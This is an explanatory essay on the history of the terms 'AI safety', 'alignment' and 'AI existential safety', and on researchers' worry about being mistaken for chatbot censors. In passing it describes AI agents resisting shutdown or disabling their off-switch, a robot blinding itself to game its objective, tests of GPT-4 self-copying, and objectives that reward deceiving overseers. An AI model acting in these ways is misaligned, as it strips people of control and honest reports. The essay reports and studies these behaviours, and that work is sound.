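# How researchers on AI catastrophe renamed their field to separate it from chatbot censorship

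## What did "AI safety" and "alignment" mean before the new names?

"AI safety" is a broad label for work on preventing harm from artificial intelligence, and people have applied it to everything from car crashes to human extinction. "Alignment" usually means getting an AI system to try to do what its designers or users intend. Since 2020, researchers who want to prevent an AI catastrophe have tried several other names for their work, including "AI existential safety", "AI notkilleveryoneism" and "superalignment". One reason was that the two older terms had come to suggest chatbots refusing requests, which some users regard as censorship. But the earliest of the new names dates from 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so this was not the only reason.

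These researchers are usually concerned with existential risk, or x-risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Many of them think that if such a catastrophe happens, it will come from superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The terms "AI safety" and "alignment" have covered both this risk and the very different matter of a chatbot's manners.

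### Three cases under one word

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for an erotic story and the chatbot declines. Its maker has trained it to turn down requests that break a content policy, a set of rules on what the product may say. Developers call such a reply a refusal. Now suppose the user asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and the chatbot declines again. The two refusals look alike and come from similar training, but an answer about the pathogen might help someone kill a great many people, while the story threatens nobody's life. In a third case, an operator tries to shut down an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, and the agent resists.

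A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers decides which requests the chatbot refuses. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and modify them, including by training the refusals away. People call the result an uncensored model, and those who make such models use "safety" to mean the refusals they remove.

Developers and researchers have used "safety" to cover sexual content, biological and chemical threats, and machines that resist being shut down. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) lists "erotic story" and "nude art" as unsafe topics, along with hacking terms such as "privilege escalation". When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that acts on the web, it switched on its biological and chemical safeguards as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. In OpenAI's document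 describing those safeguards, the next part is titled "Standard Model Safety Evaluations" and opens with disallowed content. In slides hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that a robot with a fixed objective has an incentive to disable its own off-switch.

A single list of AI safety problems can include both offensive chatbot output and catastrophic risks. The system card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a document on the model's risks, lists twelve "safety challenges", including harmful content, the proliferation of weapons and "risky emergent behaviors". OpenAI removed some erotic material from the training data and trained the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice. It also had the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources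 without help. The testers concluded that it probably could not yet do so. The range has not narrowed since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on sexual content for users under 18, needless refusals, attempts to extract biological help, and whether the model stays within the scope its users authorised.

### How "safety" came to cover so much

It would be easy to assume that catastrophe researchers owned the word and that chatbot companies later borrowed it. The record is messier.

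*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early landmark, is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. It notes that public discussion often called the prevention of accidents "AI safety". Its running example is an office cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because its objective mentions only the mess, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean. The paper also touches on agents that block their own shutdown. But Amodei, Olah and their four co-authors, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, argue that accidents can be discussed without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it can lead to imprecise speculation.

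David Krueger, an AI professor who was a founding research director at the British government's AI Safety Institute, writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* (2026) that "AI safety" came into use around 2015 as a strategy to make work on existential risk respectable by grouping it with problems like preventing self-driving car crashes. He cites *Concrete Problems* as an example. The paper fits his account but doesn't prove it, since it gives precision as its reason for leaving superintelligence aside, and Krueger was looking back after a decade. He also had a stake in the matter, as a co-author of ARCHES, the 2020 report behind the term "AI existential safety". Still, he can point to a drawback of the broad label, which is that it brought in people who did not share the concern about existential risk. Yarin Gal, his fellow research director at the institute, used "AI safety" to describe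 his own work but left out the word "existential".

Meanwhile, people who built chatbots were using "safety" in a different sense. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) is about offensive language. The researchers had crowdworkers converse with chatbots, collected about 5,000 conversations and 70,000 utterances, and trained a classifier on them to flag unsafe replies. They also tried "baked-in" safety, which replaced flagged replies in the training data with safe ones so that the finished model needed no separate filter. This technique closely resembles later refusal training and ran into a similar difficulty. A chatbot that always gives evasive answers is inoffensive but boring, so the paper scored its models on engagingness as well as safety. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) sorted chatbot failures into three kinds: producing offensive content,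 responding badly to a user's offensive content, and responding badly when someone's safety is at stake.

Also in 2021, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* described AI safety as a field that "focuses on long-term risks" from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Both usages were in use in technical papers before ChatGPT existed.

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus on what the field includes. They distinguish the concept people say they use from the one they apply in practice. When asked for a definition, AI safety researchers tend to offer something like "preventing harm from AI systems", but they often treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal and keep the term for catastrophic risks from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the broad definition is better and want practice to follow it, because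 each effort to reduce harm should be judged on its merits. Their argument is an objection to giving catastrophe work a separate name, since that would make permanent the division they want to remove.

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025), a paper from the AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society, approaches the question from an engineering perspective. It uses the psychologist Nick Haslam's idea of concept creep, the gradual broadening of words for harm. "Bullying", for instance, once meant repeated and intentional aggression by a stronger child. Its meaning crept vertically when people applied it to milder acts, and horizontally when they applied it to new kinds of conduct, such as shunning a colleague at work.

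Fearnley and Habli measure creep in the meaning of "safety" against a baseline from safety science, the discipline behind industrial standards for cars and electronic controls. In that field, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They compare this definition with what governments, institutes and researchers now write about safe AI. They find horizontal creep, which extends the term to systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software, and to existential risk. They also find vertical creep, from injury and trauma down to mental and emotional wellbeing, citing a proposal to include offensive language and sexual content in safety benchmarks.

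Fearnley and Habli argue from chosen examples and didn't count words, so their paper doesn't show how common each usage is or which came first among AI researchers. A different baseline would also give different results. Still, by the engineers' baseline, only the pathogen question plainly belongs under "safety". The erotic story came under it through vertical creep and the agent that resists shutdown through horizontal creep, so the people who worry about extinction stretched the word too, not only chatbot makers. Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the stretching was good or bad on balance, but they report that after the 2023 AI Safety Summit the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the summit's declaration had packed "pretty much all values under the sun" into the concept.

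### Where "alignment" came from

"Alignment" looked like the more precise word. It goes back at least to Russell, who raised the problem in a November 2014 online essay, *Of myths and moonshine*. An AI system picks actions that score well on a utility function, a formula for how desirable each outcome is, which a human presumably wrote. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford quoted him as saying that this function "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race", and that those values are hard to pin down. Two months later he drafted an open letter on AI research, which thousands of people signed. According to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), the letter called for AI systems to "do what we want them to do".

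Russell applied value alignment to more than preventing extinction. In slides that the Future of Life Institute put online, he wrote that we need it "even for subintelligent systems" that work around people. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he explained that he was using "value" in the economist's sense, to mean the desirability of anything at all. He wanted machines to bring him the right pizza as well as to avoid accidentally destroying the human race.

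Before 2017, Christiano had been writing about "AI control", by which he meant making an AI try to carry out its user's wishes. That year, at the suggestion of Rob Bensinger and others at MIRI, he switched to "alignment" and renamed his blog. They had proposed the word as a synonym for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the control problem, the problem of how the people who build a superintelligence can get it to act in their interests. Krueger observed in his 2021 doctoral thesis, which he quotes in his 2026 post, that "AI alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" in popularity and was more specific to existential risk.

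The term "alignment" did not keep its specific meaning, because of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger illustrates the problem with a translation example. GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next piece of text, and it did not follow instructions. But a user who typed "Strawberry" followed by "Fraise", then "Orange" followed by its French equivalent, then "Apple" and an arrow, could expect "Pomme". The model could already translate, but it had no tendency to do so when asked.

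Researchers who thought of their work as alignment had a remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the version OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models, people first write examples of good answers, and the model trains on them. Then people rank several of the model's answers from best to worst, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model generates more answers, and an algorithm adjusts it towards those the reward model scores highly. The people OpenAI hired to compare answers preferred those from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

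A former OpenAI researcher tells this story as a reproach in the 2026 essay *What just happened?*, arguing that alignment researchers did much to make ChatGPT possible and that the line between alignment research and research that simply makes AI more capable lost most of its meaning. Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, has played down its part in ChatGPT's success and thinks that plain training on good dialogues would have had much the same effect. Whichever of them is right, RLHF, which its inventors classed as "alignment" work, had become part of how companies turn a language model into a product. Companies also used it to teach models to refuse requests. A model learns to refuse to write erotic stories, for example, if the people who rank its answers prefer a polite refusal.

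The use of "alignment" and "safety" changed as AI products developed. LaCroix (2026) observes in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that most alignment research now deals with concrete problems in existing systems. RLHF is among its standard tools. One researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger remarks that the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

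### Was there a pure meaning to steal?

Some people in the field felt that the word "alignment" had been taken from them. *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T*, posted on the forum LessWrong in the months after ChatGPT's launch, accused the company of "alignment-washing", a term modeled on "greenwashing". Its author wrote that a model's toxic or biased answers are not misalignment, because "the goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone" and nobody should dilute that goal.

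Christiano replied that "alignment" had never meant this. Russell's value alignment, Bostrom's control problem and MIRI's early definition, on which an aligned system "reliably pursues beneficial goals", were all broader. Christiano's own definition covers any AI that is trying to do what its operators want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had used "alignment" for the whole study of how to build advanced AI that leads to good outcomes. Christiano thought this a terrible definition because it invites everyone to claim that their favourite problem is the one that decides the outcome. He thought the community was bad at defining its terms and smuggled contested empirical claims into the definitions, and he rejected the idea that outsiders had corrupted a clear term.

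On reflection, the post's author no longer believed that "alignment" had ever referred exclusively to existential risk. He still maintained that discussion on LessWrong had mostly been about existential risk, that the harms in Bostrom's chapter plainly did not include gender bias, and that getting GPT to understand and follow instructions was capability work relabeled as alignment. On the last point, Christiano distinguished between teaching a model to understand instructions, which he considered capability work, and training it to follow instructions it already understands, which he considered alignment.

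Christiano has the stronger case about how "alignment" was defined, and Russell's slides support him. But the post is partly right about how people used the word, and Christiano's own papers lend it some support. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated note on research he wanted to fund, he defined alignment as building AI that robustly advances human interests, then directed the money at existential risk and away from short-term problems. Krueger also remembers the word being coined for the hard technical core of existential safety. After GPT-3, the change was mainly in which problems people were facing when they used the word.

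Under Christiano's definition, a system is aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants. If the operator is a company that wants no erotica, then a chatbot that understands the request for an erotic story and declines it is aligned. The user who wanted the story may reasonably conclude that alignment is why the chatbot refused. Christiano anticipated this reaction and, in a December 2022 passage quoted by the AI researcher Stephen Casper, worried about a backlash against alignment itself.

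### Three tests for a new name

This history suggests that researchers in the field would have to use a replacement name for themselves in job titles, papers and team names, not only in jokes or complaints about the old terms. "AI safety" was well established in these uses, which is partly why it was hard to give up.

Outsiders should also take the name to mean preventing catastrophe. A journalist, minister or new employee who hears it should think of an agent that resists shutdown, or of a pathogen, before offensive language. Gal's description of himself shows that "AI safety" doesn't meet this standard inside a government institute with a research director on each side of the divide between catastrophic risks and other harms.

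The hardest test is whether the name stops others from mistaking its users for censors. The best evidence comes from people who build and modify open-weight models, since they see refusals as something to remove. A name could pass the other two tests and fail this one if those people understand that its users fear a catastrophe but still suspect them of wanting to control what models say.

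## Why did researchers fear being taken for censors?

People worried about AI catastrophe were complaining about content filters on image generators before ChatGPT existed. In September 2022 a writer who posts as Yitz, and who has some background in public and media relations, published *Public-facing Censorship Is Safety Theater, Causing Reputational Damage* on LessWrong and on the Effective Altruism Forum, another site where people discuss AI risk. Yitz began by describing a familiar experience. A company announces a model that it says will free artists to create. A user types something innocuous, and the website withholds the result as "potentially sensitive" and threatens to suspend the account, which the company presents as safety.

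Yitz had three objections. First, censors usually look bad in hindsight, as the people who wrote Hollywood's old Hays Code do. Second, filtering the output leaves the model as capable of harmful output as before and hides its faults from people who might fix them. Third, calling content censorship "AI safety", Yitz wrote, "severely damages the reputation of actual, existential AI safety advocates". Yitz worried most about the open-source movement, whose members might now work against the field instead of collaborating with it. LessWrong's *Censorship* page lists the piece with 149 points and 42 comments. Several of the comments were sharply critical.

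Three months later, just after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2022) made a related argument about "alignment" in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*. He was happy to see researchers try alignment techniques on ChatGPT, which made up facts and defended them when challenged. But he worried about companies using those techniques to produce "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems", because people frustrated with such systems might come to think that alignment just means making AI inoffensive. As an alignment researcher, he took no position on whether a model should write sexual content or comment on politics, and left that to developers, customers and legislators. He put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction at around 10–20%. He wanted to stop developers from deploying systems with a significant risk of killing everyone, and he feared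 that a "vague public conflation" of alignment with corporate policy would undermine that effort.

The argument is that companies describe their content filters as safety or alignment, so users who resent the filters conclude that filtering is what the whole field does. The field would then lose potential supporters, some of whom would train their own models. The evidence for these claims is very uneven, and the one about people training their own models comes mostly from a commenter on Christiano's post.

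### What companies called safety

OpenAI's own posts confirm the claim about companies' wording. In *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, a May 2022 post about its image generator, OpenAI wrote that it had "enhanced our safety system", and the first improvement it named was to the text filters. In July, in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, it listed further steps to improve its "safety systems": rejecting uploads that contained realistic faces, blocking attempts to depict public figures, and making its content filters more accurate.

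It's less clear that OpenAI took the word "safety" from catastrophe researchers. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that YouTube and similar platforms already had "trust and safety" work, which covered problems such as pornography and racism, and thought the two senses had come to overlap by accident. Another attributed the filters to bad press, such as Microsoft's coverage after trolls coaxed its chatbot Tay into posting racist tweets. On either account, people worried about extinction did not create the filters. Yitz still thought the field was partly to blame. Many outsiders saw OpenAI as the leading representative of AI safety, and the company's most famous safety measures were releasing the language model GPT-2 in stages and banning photorealistic faces in DALL·E.

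### The Stable Diffusion 2.0 episode

A commenter told Christiano that the backlash was "already happening". The commenter wrote that Stability AI, the company behind the open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion, had delayed version 2.0 to retrain the entire system without "NSFW" images ("not safe for work", here mostly sexual ones). Users were angry, and many began to think they would have to train their own models. The commenter knew of one person who had bought a machine with four Nvidia A100 data-centre chips because of this, and had heard rumours of a second such purchase.

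Published documents support much of this account. Stability AI announced in *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* that it had filtered the training images "to remove adult content". Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-base Model Card* confirms that the developers trained the model from scratch on the filtered images, and it gives the filter's cut-off as a "punsafe" score of 0.1. That score is a classifier's estimate of the probability that an image is explicit, so the filter discards pictures rated only slightly likely to be explicit, including many ordinary pictures of people.

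Stability AI admitted as much within weeks. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company wrote that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good images of people. It said it had "listened to our users" and loosened the filter. According to Stability AI's model card for *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, the cut-off went from 0.1 to 0.98, which removes only images that the classifier is almost certain about. The commenter is the only source for the delay, which neither of the company's announcements mentions.

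Reports from the time confirm that users were angry and alleged censorship, but they also show that the anger had several causes. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, told users that an open model could not include both children and sexual images, because people would combine them. "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW," he wrote, in a message quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Meyer (2022) noted in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* that this explanation did not prevent accusations of censorship. Users were also upset that the model could no longer produce good imitations of the game artist Greg Rutkowski, whose name had been popular in prompts, and that it had become worse at depicting celebrities.

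Mostaque denied removing any artists. He said Stability AI had replaced the component that matches text to images, and that the old version, from OpenAI, had learned from data with many more artists and celebrities than the new one had. Meyer suspected that the company was also worried about lawsuits. But if Mostaque was right, some of what users took for censorship was a side effect of replacing the component.

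The episode is weaker evidence for Christiano's fear than the commenter supposed, because Stability AI didn't use the word "safety" or "alignment" in either announcement. The critics resented the filter, but they blamed companies and said nothing about people who study extinction. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a community that made sexual images with the model, objected to the rules of Stability AI, OpenAI and Midjourney, and compared the software to an artist's brush, which nobody stops from drawing anything. In The Verge's report *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022), a Reddit user complained of "censorship" and others replied that people could add the missing data back.

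Unstable Diffusion's Kickstarter campaign is better evidence than one machine that some users wanted to train their own models. GAMINGbible's *AI generated porn project banned from Kickstarter* quotes the group's plan to spend $25,000 on training a new model with 75 million images, split about equally among anime and cosplay, work from art websites, and photographs. The campaign had raised $56,177 from 867 backers when Kickstarter banned it, according to CBR's *Kickstarter bans project involving AI-generated art*.

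That demand is real, though small in scale. Stability AI had 5,408 A100s, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*, while the commenter's example had four. Four are plenty for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on new data, and Mostaque wanted people to do that. He described the model as a pizza base that the community could top as it liked. So people who put the missing material back were using the model as its maker intended, however annoyed they were. A generator of nude pictures doesn't threaten human survival, but the commenter expected computing hardware and the skill to train models to spread, and people could later apply these to more dangerous systems.

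### From the filter to the field

Yitz supported the claim that users blame the whole field with a few tweets, picked "more-or-less randomly" from searches for "AI safety" and "AI ethics". One commenter objected that none had reached 1,000 likes, and claimed to be able to find two opposing tweets for each. Another replied that even a small random sample is informative, since the first data point carries the most information. But because Yitz searched for those terms, the results could include people who connect filters with AI safety but would miss people who dislike a filter and never think about AI safety. The tweets are therefore weak evidence of how common the connection is.

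A clearer example is a comment under Christiano's post. A reader wrote that "alignment" seemed to have turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics" without anyone noticing, and asked whether people still cared about "the X-risk thing". The reader knew the older meaning but thought a new one had replaced it, which is the confusion Christiano had predicted. Someone replied that honesty and helpfulness were each a bigger part of the alignment work on ChatGPT than political correctness. This is a single case, from a forum where nearly everyone already knew about existential risk.

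The evidence that the field was losing allies is even weaker. Yitz argued that politicians, and to a lesser degree companies, care about public opinion, so both would have a reason not to work with people in AI safety and ethics if Silicon Valley came to see them as "partisan, paternalistic censors". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum applied this to American politics, saying that tens of millions of centrists, conservatives and libertarians distrust what they see as left-wing censorship by technology companies. Yitz replied that people on the left were just as frustrated when filters blocked sex education or queer topics.

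Others doubted that this mattered. One LessWrong commenter saw no reason to read strangers' insults, said that serious thinking on the internet happens in essays, and thought a popularity contest would waste the site's reputation. Another compared the tweets to a barometer, which can predict a storm even if you don't care how it works. A third asked which influential people understood both kinds of work, disliked the filtering, sympathised with the work on existential risk, and still confused the two. That test is too strict, because Yitz was worried about people who had not yet learned the difference. But Yitz named no ally whom the field had lost, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a prominent opponent, distinguished the two concerns in a 2023 essay and rejected both.

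### Objections that a new name would not answer

One commenter replied to Yitz that the field's bad reputation had a different, older source. Researchers in AI ethics, who work on harms such as discrimination by existing systems, had long been at odds with people focused on extinction. The commenter pointed out that Timnit Gebru, a well-known AI ethics researcher and vocal critic of the AI safety community, had far more followers than any of the tweets would ever reach, so a few filters could hardly make much difference. This seems right about the relative size of the two disputes, but they involve different people. Gebru's criticism doesn't come from mistaking existential risk research for content filtering, so a clearer name wouldn't change it. But a hobbyist who has only seen the word "safety" on a blocked image might be confused, and a clearer name could help.

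Another objection came from a commenter, who told Christiano that if most customers can find an AI that suits them, a backlash should come only where a few large companies control the market and all of them are too cautious. Christiano disagreed. Someone who finds most interiors ugly, he argued, may end up in a house they like and still resent the effort of finding it and the time spent in other people's ugly houses. People also get angry about things that never affect them. He conceded that the backlash would be bigger if every AI behaved the same way. Stable Diffusion users protested even though they could keep running version 1 or fine-tune version 2, which supports his view.

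The same commenter also argued that if a few cautious companies did dominate, AI could concentrate power in the hands of developers or governments to an unprecedented degree. It might then be reasonable to oppose alignment itself, since under Christiano's definition an aligned system works for its designer. The commenter asked why researchers should work on that instead of on AI that serves the values of humanity as a whole.

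Christiano answered that any technique that works for humanity's values would probably also work for those of a smaller group. He thought the main danger of concentrated power was that rulers and owners, who have always needed a lot of human labour, may no longer need it once they have AI, however many developers there are. In his view, people who dislike what AI does for their opponents should oppose particular uses of it, or AI development altogether, rather than hope that nobody can control it. The commenter replied that developers who compete on price might still give their systems the same ideology, which governments don't forbid and may even encourage, and so gain more cultural power than universities and the press have today. Christiano thought that this might be illegal if a company put its own preferences ahead of its customers', and that it would at least make the company a political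 target. But he accepted that some near-term uses of alignment might annoy people on the losing side of such a conflict.

Another reader objected that "AI developers do not share my values," so systems aligned with those developers would definitely not do what the reader wanted, while unaligned ones might. Christiano replied that people who don't share your values can still make products you like, as usually happens in markets. That may be true of consumer products, but it doesn't dispute the reader's premise. The reader understood Christiano's definition and objected to it. A new name can't settle that disagreement about who should control AI, though it can correct misunderstandings.

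Clearer communication might make things worse with some critics. A commenter under Yitz's post agreed that people resent paternalism they never consented to, and pointed to Yudkowsky's idea of a "pivotal act", a decisive step that would prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. The commenter thought this would mean taking control of the whole future, the "ultimate paternalism", and that everyone would have good reason to unite against it. Someone who objects to a company blocking pictures may well object more strongly to a pivotal act.

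### What the authors advised besides new words

Yitz's proposals, which Yitz described as intuition without rigorous evidence, were mostly aimed at companies, which should keep visible censorship to a minimum and admit when a filter exists to protect them from liability. Yitz thought that saying "we'll get sued" does less harm than saying "we know what's best for you", even when the company believes the latter. Many users had already guessed at such motives. One commenter noted that Midjourney readily made gory images but rejected Botticelli's *Venus*, and that few people saw this as anything but a company protecting itself. Yitz also wanted people in the field to talk to journalists, who otherwise rely on press releases to understand it.

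Yitz recommended that companies that must block something leave it out of the training data rather than refuse requests for it, because users would find that less oppressive. One reader called this tactical advice on slipping censorship past people, and said that censorship should be blatant so that people know they can trust you. Two months later Stability AI did roughly what Yitz had recommended, and users still accused it of censorship. This was not an ideal test, because users could compare the new model with version 1, and the filter had also spoiled ordinary pictures of people. But it suggests that hiding a restriction in the training data doesn't protect a company from the accusation once users notice what is missing.

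Christiano wanted people to keep the term "alignment" for the technical problem and to argue separately about what companies do with the solution. Casper accepted his worry about a backlash but disputed that work on existential safety is separate from work on present-day systems. One commenter suggested that OpenAI state prominently in ChatGPT's interface that the model is aligned to the people OpenAI chose to rate its answers, so that frustrated users could blame OpenAI instead of the whole idea of steering a model. Otherwise, the commenter feared, those users might build their own models without trying to align them with anyone, even themselves.

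Yitz asked for specialised terms, new or existing, that would separate reducing bias from reducing existential risk. One reader suggested "security", arguing that the word was more prestigious and had a more relevant body of knowledge behind it. Another objected that boat security is about thieves and boat safety is about people falling overboard, and that alignment was more like boat safety. A third replied that an advanced AI comes with an adversary built in, because in this case "the boat is thinking". A commenter in the same discussion was already using "AI x-safety", short for "AI existential safety".

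## What was "AI existential safety" meant to set apart?

"AI x-safety" is short for "AI existential safety," a term that was already two years old when Yitz's readers were looking for better words. In 2020, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* examined how each of twenty-nine directions in AI research might help humanity avoid extinction. Andrew Critch, who worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's group at Berkeley, wrote it with Krueger, who was at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

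ARCHES uses "existential" to refer only to extinction. It excludes futures in which people survive but civilisation stagnates or goes permanently wrong, although Bostrom counts those as existential catastrophes too. Critch and Krueger thought people could agree more easily on what extinction is, and on wanting to avoid it, than on which other futures are just as bad.

They did not think "AI safety" could make this distinction, because in their view it should cover "any safety issue arising from the use of AI systems", however small. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian is a safety problem, but it doesn't threaten the species. They did see connections, since a method that makes cars safe might also work on more powerful systems, or might fail on them after giving everyone false confidence. They also thought that problems of fairness and accountability, usually classed as ethics, could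 come to affect human survival once AI affects the whole world. But they held that the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to pose any existential risk.

### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger also argued that an AI system does not have to beat humans at nearly everything to be deadly, just as a virus can kill an organism without being cleverer than it. They therefore defined a category broader than superintelligence, which they called "prepotent" AI. An AI technology is prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if no group of humans could stop or reverse the transformation, even if they all agreed to try.

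In one of their examples, idealistic people set up corporations that run without human managers, perhaps to make finance or manufacturing more efficient. These corporations outcompete the ones that people run. Other machine-run firms move into mining, oil drilling and forestry and sell raw materials to the rest, until the machine-run firms can supply one another with everything they need. The firms then no longer need to buy anything from humans, who lose the influence that trade gave them. If this economy keeps growing and nobody can stop it, it is prepotent, although no machine in it needs to be superintelligent and no single developer is responsible for it.

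It could then kill everyone as a side effect of producing waste or consuming resources. Critch and Krueger support this claim with what they call the human fragility argument. People need a narrow range of air, water, temperature and food, while machines can already operate under the ocean and on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would therefore kill humans, just as most planets picked at random would.

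This is the weakest step in the example. People would be building the economy to serve people, and their laws and habits would shape it for a long time, so the result would not be like a planet picked at random. Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much coordinated effort goes into safety, and they don't try to estimate it.

### A complaint about cars

CHAI announced the report on 30 May 2020, two and a half years before ChatGPT (*Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations”*, 2020). Critch explained the choice of words that September in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). He gave much the same history of "AI safety" as Krueger later did, and called the phrase a euphemism for preventing extinction. He wasn't sure people had been wrong to use it that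 way, because he thought computer scientists before 2018 found it hard to discuss any bad outcome of their work. But by 2020 he had often heard people say that self-driving car navigation was "not really AI safety", and he objected that AI safety should include keeping AI-driven cars from crashing.

Critch's complaint was almost the reverse of Yitz's, which was that companies put too much under "safety". Critch thought his own colleagues were leaving too much out, and he wanted them to keep "safety" broad and use a narrower term for their own work. Krueger describes the motive a little differently in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, as a fight against the dilution of "AI safety", but he too was thinking of cars.

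The term therefore did not begin as a way to avoid the charge of censorship, although people who feared that charge could later adopt it. Critch was also not trying to distance himself from researchers who study bias. He told the interviewer that anyone who gets irate with people for worrying about unfair lending instead of extinction is slowing the shift toward computer scientists talking openly about harm, which both groups need.

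In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger feared that existential safety might someday become politicised, as climate change had, so that people would judge the arguments by party. They also feared that too many false alarms, or an association with science fiction, would stop people from taking the subject seriously. In *All of Andrew Critch's Comments + Replies*, a page of his posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Critch gives another reason for being explicit. He wanted a cause that people could support without also accepting the effective altruism movement or longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today.

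### The funder's definition and the three cases

Critch soon loosened the definition himself. In November 2020, he posted *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion. It defined AI existential safety as preventing risks from AI "comparable to or greater than human extinction in terms of their moral significance". This definition includes some of the terrible futures that ARCHES had left out.

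The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds research and campaigns for binding AI regulation, had to decide which applicants counted as working on AI existential safety. Its *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* covers two kinds of work: analysing how AI could most plausibly cause an existential catastrophe, and technical research that could help make that risk extremely low. It follows Bostrom in including catastrophes other than extinction, so it is broader than the definition in ARCHES. Preventing car collisions, stopping software that predicts reoffending from discriminating by race, and making AI more competent in general do not automatically qualify, but they can if a researcher does them as part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk.

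The institute sorts research by its purpose, while Critch was more willing to sort it by subject. He scored ten existing research areas on how much they help existential safety. Fairness in machine learning got 6 out of 10, while preference learning, which includes the RLHF technique used to train chatbots how to behave, got 1. He called the scores entirely subjective.

None of these definitions covers the chatbot that declines to write an erotic story. The agent that resists shutdown fits best. Critch and Krueger treat shutdown as a basic means of keeping control and give it its own research direction, and the institute lists work on AI systems whose objectives would reward deceiving their overseers. An agent that its operator can unplug is not prepotent, but it matters because a later one might be harder to unplug.

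Critch and Krueger list biological weapons among their "omitted risks", along with nuclear and chemical ones, and their technical directions do not explicitly address them. Under the institute's definition, research on preventing AI from helping someone make a pathogen would count only if the resulting disease could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A plague that killed a hundred million people would not be an existential catastrophe if the world recovered. Taken literally, the name would exclude erotica, but also much of what people who work on catastrophic risk want to prevent.

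The name also doesn't imply that people should be free to modify models. In one scenario in ARCHES, a group deploys a powerful system that lacks some key ability, and the system acquires it from another group's open-source algorithm. Critch and Krueger suggest obfuscating a system's code before sharing it if people could modify the system into a threat to public safety. They also want close monitoring of access to hardware that could reverse-engineer near-prepotent systems. A hobbyist who removes refusals from image generators could understand what existential safety means and still see it as a threat to the hobby.

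### Existential safety and alignment

Critch and Krueger also wanted to separate existential safety from alignment. In early 2023 Krueger complained on the Alignment Forum that people used "AI alignment" in three ways: for getting AI to do what we want, for getting it to try to do what we want, and as a new brand for the community that works on existential safety. He wanted to keep only the second meaning, because the first describes most AI research and the third suggests that alignment is the only way to prevent extinction.

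He gave several reasons to doubt that it is. Governance, coordination, and technical methods for checking systems before anyone relies on them can also reduce the risk. Making AI somewhat better aligned might mostly increase demand for it. Even perfect alignment might not be enough. He wrote that if everyone woke up a million times smarter tomorrow, the world might end by noon.

In the machine economy, for example, each corporation could be doing just what its founder asked. Christiano had already debated this with Critch in 2020, in the comments on the post with the scores. Christiano argued for alignment because AI systems may end up trying to do things nobody wants, and this is less likely if developers can control what their systems try to do. He also expected firms, markets and democracies to use aligned AI much as they use people now.

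Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual power doesn't make a society healthier and may only bring a disaster closer. He thought the largest share of the risk came from problems other than individual systems having the wrong goals. They disagreed about whether existing institutions could keep up once everyone has obedient AI. Christiano suspected the dispute came from different estimates of how large the various risks are, and neither had data that could settle it.

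Some readers changed their minds. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a 2020 response to Critch's interview, admits that its author had assumed solving alignment would prevent an AI catastrophe.

### Objections to the name

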